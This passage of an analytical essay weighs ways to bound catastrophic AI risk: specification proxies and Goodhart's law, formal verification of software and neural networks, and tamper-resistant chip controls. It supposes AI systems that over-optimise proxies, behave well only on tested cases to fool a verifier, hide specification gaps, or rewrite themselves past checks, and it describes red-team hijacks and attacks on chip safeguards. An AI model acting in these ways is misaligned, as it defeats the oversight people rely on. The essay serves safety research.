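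A stricter rule would catch more of them but also block more legitimate research. Omohundro thinks that when nobody can tell what is safe, people should be extremely cautious and a system's maker should have to demonstrate its safety. He points out that committees already have to approve risky work in biological laboratories. His approach is sensible, but we could still only estimate the chance that a committee would approve something dangerous.

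### How a good proxy goes bad

A screening rule is a proxy for danger, something easier to define that usually goes along with it. Proxies often work well until somebody tries hard to satisfy them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Among human carers, a low number of falls is probably a sign of good care, but a home-care robot could reduce falls to zero by never letting the resident leave her chair.

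A more capable system makes the problem worse because it considers more options. Suppose one in every thousand plans that a proxy accepts is harmful. Someone who picks an accepted plan at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful one. A system that compares a million accepted plans has about a thousand harmful ones to choose from. If ignoring people's welfare makes a plan cheaper or faster, the plan that scores best on the system's task may well be one of those thousand. The verifier won't reject that plan, because it satisfies the proxy.

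Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A system can fully meet a limit of one fall a year, but a system told to minimize falls might keep restricting a resident until the resident stops moving. Setting a limit reduces the incentive to over-optimize the specification, but the system's main task can still reward harm. A robot meant to save nurses' time would still have an incentive to take harmful shortcuts that stayed within the limit on falls.

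An AI could try to learn what people want by watching them instead of using a written proxy, but the same behaviour can fit several different sets of preferences, however much of it the AI sees. A woman who always takes the stairs may like exercise or be afraid of lifts. If she breaks her leg, she may want to take the lift in the first case but not in the second. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that people usually can't interpret a learned specification, so they would have trouble finding its mistakes before the AI exploits them.

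### Ways to make a specification safer

A specification can forbid more than necessary instead of defining harm exactly, as the slow-walk limit for robots does. For more general AI, researchers have suggested requiring that the system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such rules are most useful when doing less is safer. A ban on touching people would prevent a care robot from crushing a resident's hand, but also from helping her up after a fall. A cautious rule can also guard against the wrong harm. For example, a limit on force does not stop a robot from handing out the wrong pills.

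Another approach is to write requirements for a whole system and leave some of its parts undefined. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require the car as a whole not to hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that ranks such requirements, so that a car might cross a road marking to avoid a person. They would also give the car a smaller set of core rules for situations its designers didn't plan for. This works for cars because a collision is a physical event that engineers can define. For a chatbot, the whole system includes its readers and everyone they might affect, so considering the whole system makes the specification harder to write.

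Developers could also require an AI to satisfy several specifications at once, so that a harmful plan would have to get past all of them. This helps only if the specifications have different gaps, and ten written by people with similar training may all leave out the same harm. Extra specifications also block a larger share of useful actions. If each of the ten wrongly rejects 5% of safe plans, and these mistakes are independent, together they reject about 40% of safe plans.

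AI may help most by finding what people have failed to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. Given the two definitions of harm above, an AI might give the example of a hospital that treats nobody. People could then decide whether they want a definition under which that hospital harms no one. Comparing two candidates can't reveal a harm that both miss. An AI critic might find that harm, unless it has the same blind spot or is deliberately hiding the gap.

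Dalrymple and his co-authors reply, correctly, that most approaches to AI safety share these difficulties, because they also have to formalise what the AI should aim for. But a developer who claims a bound needs the specification to be right from the start, whereas one who relies on tests and monitoring can correct a bad target after seeing its effects, at least if the damage is not catastrophic.

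### Turning intentions into requirements

The clearest progress is in ordinary software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. AI has made this gap more important because it can write code much faster than people can check whether the code does what they wanted. Lahiri considers translating informal intentions into checkable requirements the key challenge in making AI-written software reliable.

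He describes a range of methods, so that developers can match the effort to how reliable the software needs to be. The simplest method uses a few tests to settle likely misunderstandings. For example, if a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of names and "Ana" appears twice, the program could keep one copy or delete both. An AI can show the user both results and turn her choice into a test. For more demanding uses, a full specification states everything the program should do, so that a verifier can prove it does. Developers can also write the request in a specialised language from which a computer generates correct code.

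The early results Lahiri surveys are encouraging. Asking users about tests made programs more accurate. AI-written postconditions (statements that must be true when a piece of code finishes) caught real bugs that earlier methods had missed. Some systems have turned an informal description into code with a proof that the code is correct.

These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that work on provable safety need not wait for a formal definition of "Don't harm humans", because requirements that are easy to specify can already make AI much safer. In cybersecurity, for instance, an owner can say who should have access to a computer, and a programmer can judge whether the answer in an example is right.

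No single user's intention defines harm to society. The people at risk may never see the examples used to specify it, and if they do, they may disagree about what counts as harm. Better tools can help them write down what they agree on, but nobody has shown how to put an upper limit on the chance that the resulting specification leaves out a catastrophe.

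## Whether proofs can be produced for systems of the size required

A complete specification is no use if nobody can prove that the AI meets it. Some researchers think such a proof is impossible in principle for a truly general AI. Others accept that proofs could exist but doubt that anyone can produce them for the software and neural networks that matter.

### What no verifier can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to any property of programs' behaviour, rather than their code, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

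No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program X stops, someone could write a new program that runs X, which has no access to the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve exactly when X stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses similar reasoning to prove that, under unusual definitions of the terms, no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. An AI is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

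Suppose an AI judges whether programs always stop, and someone writes a program that asks the AI whether that same program stops. If the AI says yes, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe AI can't say that the program stops, because saying so would make it false. The program therefore does stop, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this in a few lines. Since the AI can never give the right answer, it isn't an AGI by this definition. The full proof also covers AIs that answer partly at random, and Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network.

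The theorem is a weak reason to give up on bounding catastrophic risk. The AI fails on a puzzle built around its own answer, just as a person cannot correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" A second AI could solve the first one's puzzle. "Safe" here also means truthful, and an AI that answers "don't know" to a contrived puzzle harms nobody. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may allow an AI to have all three properties.

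In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible. Gumbau Mezquita defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, and a verifier as an algorithm that must correctly classify every possible program as safe or unsafe.

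Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound (never passing an unsafe system) and complete (passing every safe one) when there is no limit on the inputs. Real computers are finite, so in principle someone could check every state of one particular machine. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a verifier that works for all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

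The paper then considers an AI that rewrites itself. If the rewriting process can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change its safety. This result applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe. A second AGI that supervised the first would have the same problem, and so would a third that supervised the second.

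Gumbau Mezquita also proves that an AI can fool any verifier that looks only at its behaviour in a finite number of cases, by behaving well in exactly those cases. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but the paper mistakenly extends it to every verifier that finishes in a finite time. A verifier that reads a program's code can cover infinitely many cases without trying each one, just as we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number.

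### Designing systems so that proofs exist

These theorems apply to a verifier that must give the right answer for every program, and engineers don't need one. Omohundro replies that engineers can design each system so that its safety is provable. If they also refuse to run anything without a proof, the verifier can be both sound and fast, though it will be incomplete because it will reject some safe systems.

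No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. But if a programmer adds a counter that shuts a program down after a million steps, it is trivial to prove that the program stops. The program then can't finish any task that needs more steps.

The same approach works for an AI that rewrites itself. A fixed checker outside the AI could accept a new version only if it came with a proof that it met the specification. If the original version was safe and the checker never accepted a false proof, every later version would be safe too. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in concluding that only an AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The paper does describe the drawbacks well. The AI has to wait for each check, and it can't make safe improvements whose safety is too hard to prove. A developer racing competitors might not accept either drawback.

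Rice's theorem doesn't show how many useful programs have an equivalent that is easy to verify. It could be nearly all of them or very few, and only attempts to verify real systems can settle the question.

### A kernel, a quadcopter and a helicopter

One of the best-known attempts is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) that can keep other programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 more proving it correct, and another nine improving their tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code.

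The proof of seL4 shows that its code does what its specification requires in every case, which rules out many of the mistakes that hackers exploit. Further proofs show that seL4 enforces its rules about which programs may use which resources, and that its machine code behaves like its source code. seL4 is only slightly slower than an unverified alternative, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 to pass a message between programs.

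At the same rate, verifying ten million lines would take 11,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so the job would have occupied all of them for more than two years. Ammann notes in her thesis for ARIA that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, so the true effort might be greater.

But seL4 took an unusual amount of work. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), took only three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. Fisher and her co-authors suggest two reasons. A compiler's specification is shorter than a kernel's, because the translated program only has to behave like the original. A compiler also works in separate stages, which engineers can verify one at a time.

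DARPA used this kind of software in HACMS, the programme behind the helicopter test mentioned earlier, to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. The programme began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and took over a quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

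Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a restricted programming language, which prevents common memory errors but can't express every possible program. This is Omohundro's reply in practice. The new software had about 80,000 lines, and the engineers proved three things about it:

- It is free of the memory errors that many attacks rely on.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
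- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

The next trial was more realistic, because engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. seL4 divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two sections. One ran the verified, security-critical code, and the other ran the ordinary Linux operating system with unverified camera software. The red team got full control of the Linux section. During a flight they destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

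Boeing configured its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, similarly. The red team couldn't break out of its section either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. In the final trial, even malware from a disloyal maintenance worker or a tampered camera couldn't make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

The engineers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that remote attackers had no physical access to it. They did not prove that an operator's messages would always arrive, since an enemy could jam the radio, or that the helicopter would never crash.

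The assumptions behind a proof can fail. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, which has a formally verified core. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no errors in the verified core of the kind that appeared in every other compiler tested.

The HACMS trials don't quite support Dalrymple's bolder conclusion that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs and that a defender who does everything possible will beat any attacker. The engineers proved particular properties of particular components, and six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that one was impossible. But HACMS did show that a small verified core can protect a system full of unverified software. That is encouraging for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper's central checker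 could be far smaller than the AI it controls. Much of the rest of a gatekeeper doesn't exist yet. For example, Dalrymple notes that someone would have to write and verify the software that lets seL4 work with Nvidia's chips.

### Why neural networks are harder

Ordinary software has parts with separate purposes, so a proof can deal with them one at a time. A neural network's behaviour comes from all its weights together, and nobody arranged them to make a proof easier. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero, so each extra unit can double the number of cases to consider. One standard test uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 units, but that allows up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units.

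Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations by working with ranges. Given a range for each input, a tool calculates a range that contains every possible output. If everything in that range is acceptable, the tool has proved the property.

The calculated range is often too wide to be useful. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1, copies it along two separate paths, and subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always zero, but a tool that doesn't account for the copies being equal will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

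Researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again compared how fast the tools are and how well they scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 groups of tasks from the round before, including these:

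| What the network does | Weights | Numbers in the input | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label |
| Advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows ten stated rules |
| Labels small images, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes in colour don't change the label |
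| Predicts how power will flow through a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The prediction stays close to the grid's physical limits |
| Labels photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing some or all of the pixels slightly doesn't change the label |

Tool makers and other researchers proposed these tasks, and the tools may not have solved them all. A tool gets no points for a case it can't finish within the time limit, which is often two minutes. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. One group of tasks included networks with up to 68 million weights but only five input numbers, which leaves a tool far fewer ways to split the input.

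The transformers are the most relevant to advanced AI because chatbots use the same kind of network. The designers cut these transformers to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with a simpler one to make them easier to verify. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, tens of thousands of times as many as these transformers have.

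The properties proved so far fall further short of what a bound on catastrophic risk requires than the network sizes do. Proving that a label stays the same when a picture changes slightly doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will do well on other pictures. In the chatbot task, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that takes them as input. Nobody has written a comparable property for "never helps anyone build a weapon".

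The verification tools can have bugs too. The competition organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. One group of tasks consists entirely of networks with hidden flaws, so a tool that reports one as proved correct probably has a bug. When tools give different answers, the organisers accept that the property holds unless someone produces a valid counterexample. Such a result depends on a large, complicated tool, whereas a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof.

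### Certificates that AI learns

For AI that controls a machine, researchers can make the proof easier by finding a suitable certificate. The danger score in the electricity grid example was one kind. Another is a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the energy keeps falling wherever the pendulum starts, researchers can show, without calculating the pendulum's path, that it must eventually come to rest.

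People used to devise these formulas by hand, which is impractical for complicated systems. Researchers now train a second neural network to produce the score. A verifier then looks for any state in which the score breaks its rule, such as by rising when it should fall. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and check again. Once the verifier proves that no such state exists, the score is a valid certificate, regardless of how the AI found it. Ammann considers these neural certificates promising for systems such as power grids, where an ordinary proof may be infeasible.

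With a certificate, the verifier only has to check one step ahead instead of the whole future. It still has to account for what the controller might do in every state, so the controller's size still matters. The certificate tasks in the 2025 competition used networks with at most about 4,000 weights and six inputs. One task involved a drone that moves in only two dimensions, and even that used a small neural network in place of the real physics. The method could make industrial controllers much safer, but a general-purpose AI is far larger and more complex than that drone system.

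### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Instead of verifying a large neural network, developers can have it write ordinary software and verify that software. This depends on making proofs take much less work than they did for the seL4 microkernel.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI to produce proofs, using only mathematics and computer science. It would translate published results into formal language, try to prove them, and learn from each success. Since it would interact only with a proof checker, it would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to do harm. Omohundro said the same year that several experts expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD.

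In 2025 *Nature* published a paper by Hubert and colleagues on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that wrote formal proofs at the level of a mathematics olympiad for school pupils. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People can accept AlphaProof's proofs without trusting AlphaProof. They need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the problem they meant, and Lean's checker verifies the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this division of labour for safety proofs, and it already works in mathematics.

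Progress in software verification is harder to measure. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes an AI prover for Isabelle, the proof system that seL4 uses. It runs on an ordinary computer and has proved some statements that Isabelle's standard automatic tools could not. AI models wrote all of its code, although they struggled with the more complex parts. *IsabeLLM* (2026) presents a similar system for verifying consensus, the process by which computers in a network agree on a shared record. A language model drafts the proof, an older automatic tool fills in steps the model got wrong, and Isabelle checks the result.

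Several papers use seL4 as a test, including *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem that experts proved in three steps but that existing language models struggled with. To address this, it uses a specially trained model to suggest each step and fixed rules to repair the mistakes. *PROMISE* (2026) tests an AI prover on 223 theorems from the seL4 project and counts a proof only if Isabelle can replay it.

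These tests were easier than verifying a new system because people had already written the definitions and broken the main result into smaller theorems. None of them required AI to verify a whole kernel from scratch. But some used models that newer ones now outperform, so their results may well understate what AI can do now.

Producing proofs needs to take far less work, because AI has also reduced the work of writing code. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own. The testers estimated the job would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, proving that much code correct would take about 18 person-years. AI would have to reduce the work of proof by a factor of 50 to 450 just to match the time a human would need to write the code.

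Even if finding proofs took no work, people would still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a project needs ten years of work to find its proofs and one year to write the specification. If AI makes finding proofs a hundred times faster, the total falls from 11 years to 1.1. Another hundredfold speedup saves only about five more weeks, because writing the specification is now nearly all of the work.

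Success in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to safety, because a prover needs a statement to prove. An olympiad problem comes with that statement already settled. Engineers can write the requirement for a compiler in a sentence, and for a kernel with a lot of effort. Nobody has written the statement to prove for an AI that advises millions of people.

### How strong the guarantees are

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels by how strong a guarantee each verifier gives. The examples in this table are not theirs.

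| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | A company's assurance that its AI is safe |
| 1 | Improvised tests | Red-teamers try whatever occurs to them |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every new model takes the same safety test |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random | A tool tries thousands of random inputs |
| 4 | An automatic search for failures that adapts to the system's responses | One AI keeps rewording a request that another has refused |
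| 5 | The same kind of search, also using the system's internal states | The attacking AI can see which parts of the network respond |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever | A random search that never rules any input out |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | The search begins where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time | A search that can report it has covered 90% of cases |
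| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | seL4 and the properties proved in HACMS |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The program with a counter that stops it |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above on its scale of verification methods. For a formal proof, Level 9 is enough, because people only have to understand the short program that checks the proof, not the proof itself, which for the seL4 operating system kernel is 480,000 lines long. Level 8 can be much weaker than it sounds. After a trillion trillion tests of a system with 300 bits of memory, an accurate verifier would report that almost everything was still unchecked.

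Proofs about small neural networks can also reach Level 9 if the tool that produced them is sound. Most of the evidence about leading AI models comes from tests and red-teaming, which are at Levels 1 to 4, or Level 5 when developers also examine a model's internal signals.

A high level doesn't mean the property is important. A company could have a Level 9 proof that the computer running its AI never reveals a password, but only Level 4 evidence that the AI won't help someone make a virus.

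## Where hardware controls are weak

Controls built into AI chips depend on nobody tampering with the hardware, as does a proof that a computer never reveals a password. But the person the controls restrict usually keeps the chips in their own building. Even a tamper-proof control covers only the chips that carry it, and it measures computing rather than danger. It may also give somebody the power to switch off other people's computers.

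### The owner holds the chip

The engineers who built the verified helicopter software assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch it. Designers of chip controls can't assume this, because the chip's owner may be the attacker. An owner can keep a chip for years and study it in private. Petrie and Aarne think a government that owns chips might have hundreds of specialists working to defeat the controls. Even a flawless proof about the software on a security processor doesn't help if someone has altered the processor.

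Petrie and Aarne's report on flexHEG, the programmable security system for AI chips, lists six kinds of attack. The table shows the safeguards the designers propose against each.

| Kind of weakness | What could go wrong | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in low-level software | The security processor does something its designers did not intend | A small processor with a public design |
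| Gaps in the rule | A forbidden job counts as a permitted one | Rules that governments can update |
| Physical tampering | The owner interferes with the hardware | A sealed enclosure and inspections |
| Hidden weaknesses from the design or the factory | A maker or government leaves itself a way in | Processors from several makers, and scans of randomly chosen chips |
| Secret changes to a cluster | Chips that should be separate work together | Encrypted links between chips that identify themselves |
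| Theft of signing keys | A thief issues licences or rules | Signatures from several parties |

Petrie and Aarne consider hardware security more favourable to attackers than cryptography is, and note that makers of secure devices often rely on keeping their designs secret. When they wrote in April 2025, only four products held the top rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant security devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older device from one of the same companies. Petrie and Aarne don't know how well the four would withstand a physical attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the technology to AI chips.

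Petrie and Aarne judge that software records backed by the security features in today's chips are probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. Nvidia did not claim that its version of these features would resist sophisticated tampering. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to have important weaknesses, partly because chipmakers rush products to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

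In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of a purpose-built system was feasible but uncertain how secure it could be. They did not intend their prototype, which used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, to meet all the security requirements. The following year, Aarne and Petrie wrote that "a very high degree of assurance" was probably achievable with enough time, but conceded that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or the logical design of a chip. They gave no probability of failure, so the chance that the hardware fails to do what a proof describes is still a guess.

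### What inspections can add

The designers' best reply is that a well-equipped laboratory might be able to break into one chip, but training a leading model takes thousands, and inspectors can check a random sample. If a state has tampered with 1% of its million registered chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip.

Smaller schemes are harder to catch. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. If a state had tampered with only that many out of a million, 300 random inspections would miss all of them 54% of the time. Inspecting about 6,700 chips, still less than 1% of the total, would cut that chance to one in a million. Random inspection can therefore bound undetected tampering among chips on the register, as long as inspectors recognise tampering when they see it.

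The main weakness of inspecting a sample of chips is that inspectors may not recognise tampering. If there is a 1% chance that a state can tamper without leaving any sign they would recognise, the chance of missing the scheme stays above 1% however many chips they check. The sample also has to be random, and an owner who can report some chips as lost or unavailable can keep them out of it. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

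Inspection can't stop a government that decides to break an agreement openly. Only the enclosure's mechanism for disabling the chip can, and it must work almost every time. If it failed on 1% of a million chips, the government would keep 10,000 working chips, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

A more sensitive enclosure will sometimes react when nobody is attacking. If each chip had a one in 1,000 chance per year of destroying itself by mistake, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. Owners also need to repair equipment. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, Meta had 466 interruptions, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A seal that technicians can open makes repairs easier but gives an attacker more opportunities to tamper.

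Rival countries could reduce the danger of hidden weaknesses by building the chips' protection together. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each built by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a design the other couldn't get past. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't do the same with the security processor, because its maker might use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other side's chips. Using duplicate processors avoids relying on one maker, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. These precautions should make the system more trustworthy, but they don't provide an estimate of how often it would fail.

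### Chips that carry no controls

Controls built into new chips don't affect chips already in use. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI that Petrie and Aarne cite, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had controls from a certain date, older chips would provide 43% of the total after one year and about 8% after three. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would still provide 30% after three years.

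Aarne and Petrie accept that the older chips would need managing through registers and inspections. They would probably exempt the graphics chips in consumers' computers, and they expect malicious groups could get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of international security risks.

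The reply works for keeping control of the leading models, but a bound on catastrophic risk also has to cover what the remaining chips can do. Those chips stay as powerful as they were even as their share of the total shrinks, and better training methods let them do more. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after three years an old cluster could train a model that would originally have needed one about 23 times as large.

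A limit on the links between chips can fail to stop a large training run when engineers have a strong reason to work around it, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. American export rules had kept the company from buying Nvidia's H100 chip, so it used the H800, on which the fast links between neighbouring chips have about half the capacity. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. They also used a design in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active for each token. The training run took 56 days on about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model, though the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure efficiency precisely.

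An agreement with Nvidia alone would not cover AI chips from AMD, Amazon, Intel and Huawei, or the chips that Google designs and uses to train its models. The American government can regulate American companies, but it can't require Huawei to add controls. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a system that fits several makers' chips and that countries could add at short notice. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment could also slow the spread of chips without controls, though they would give China more reason to develop its own equipment.

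### Models that already exist

A cap on training doesn't restrict the use of models already trained. Using a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a group that could never build a leading model may still be able to run a stolen or freely published one. Newer methods also let a model perform better by using more computing to answer. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that they didn't yet know how important it would be to control work other than the main training run.

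Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the files of new models so that they run only on chips with controls. A thief who copied the files would also need approved chips and permission to use the model on them. This would be a large improvement over a training cap, and is one of the few hardware proposals that directly addresses misuse of a finished model. But it depends on developers encrypting their models from the start. Nobody can add the protection to files already public, and old chips would still run them.

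### Counting calculations is easier than judging them

A security system can observe a chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several of these sources, since a cheat would have to falsify all of them. Together they could provide a reliable count of the calculations a chip has done, but they can't show what somebody will do with the result.

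Even measures of size can rank models differently. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so a rule based on the number of weights would treat V3 as larger. But Llama uses all its weights for each piece of text, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, so a rule based on the number of calculations may treat V3 as smaller. Neither number measures how useful a model would be to someone making a weapon.

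Petrie and Aarne describe three ways for a system to check more than the size of a job:

- Developers could use approved programming tools that refuse forbidden jobs.
- The system could scan a job's code and its use of the chip, and infer what kind of job it is.
- The developer could make a specific claim about the job, which the system would then verify.

The last approach seems the most promising for narrow facts, such as how much data a training run used. Scanning is more ambitious. Rice's theorem rules out a scanner that classifies every program correctly, so a practical one has to let some forbidden jobs through or block some permitted ones. Suppose one job in 100,000 is dangerous, and a scanner catches 99% of dangerous jobs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would stop about a thousand harmless jobs for every dangerous one. Few owners would tolerate that, so regulators would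 face pressure to make the scanner more lenient.

Aarne and Petrie argue that technical thresholds for deciding which chips to regulate are always imperfect but can work if people monitor and renegotiate them. The same argument supports a limit on computing used only as a first filter. It gives much weaker support for treating that limit as a bound on catastrophic risk, because a regulator would have to know the threshold was too high before a model below it caused a catastrophe.

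### Who holds the switch

Nvidia has objected to building remote shutdown into its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such features would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He compared them with the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s to protect communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and it failed. Reber distinguished built-in switches from optional software that users control, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

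Days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not the allegation was true, the episode shows that a proposal to control chips can make a rival suspicious of them before anyone has built the control. Aarne and Petrie recognise this problem, and mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. They expect that some states would accept only a new design that they had helped to create.

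Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch that one company or government controls. The flexHEG proposals are meant to avoid such a switch by publishing the design and dividing control. Petrie and colleagues would let a chip's owner review anything the chip sends out, so nobody could use it to collect information secretly. The owner could also compile each update from public code.

If new rules need signatures from five of seven governments, a thief needs five signing keys to impose a rule. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least five would be stolen would be about one in 480 million. The true chance could be much higher, because the governments might store their keys on the same kind of device, and one flaw could then expose them all.

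The same arrangement lets any three of the seven governments block an update. If chips stop working unless they receive regular updates, those three could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Lowering the requirement to four signatures would mean it took four governments to block an update, but it would also make an abusive rule easier to impose.

To protect chip owners from a government that misuses the updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips can work together. Aarne and Petrie compare such a baseline to a bill of rights. However, it would also let owners escape any stricter rules that governments adopted later. If the baseline limited only cluster size, the chips could guarantee only that limit. Governments could suspend the right to return to the baseline in an emergency, but owners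 would then have to trust them not to declare one falsely.

The ability to shut AI down could itself cause great harm if hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on it. Any estimate of how much risk the controls remove should also count the risk that somebody misuses them.

### The Chip Security Act

America's Chip Security Act is a much more modest proposal, and a useful test of what governments are prepared to require. It aims to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the Act to the annual defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require some way of checking whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination.

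The department could send inspectors to count the chips, accept regular statements from a reliable company that all of them were accounted for, or check each chip's location remotely. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The June text of the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also doesn't direct the department to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States. The department could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other conditions held. One of those conditions is that export powers have failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips without such controls, so this gap in coverage could become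 a reason to drop the controls.

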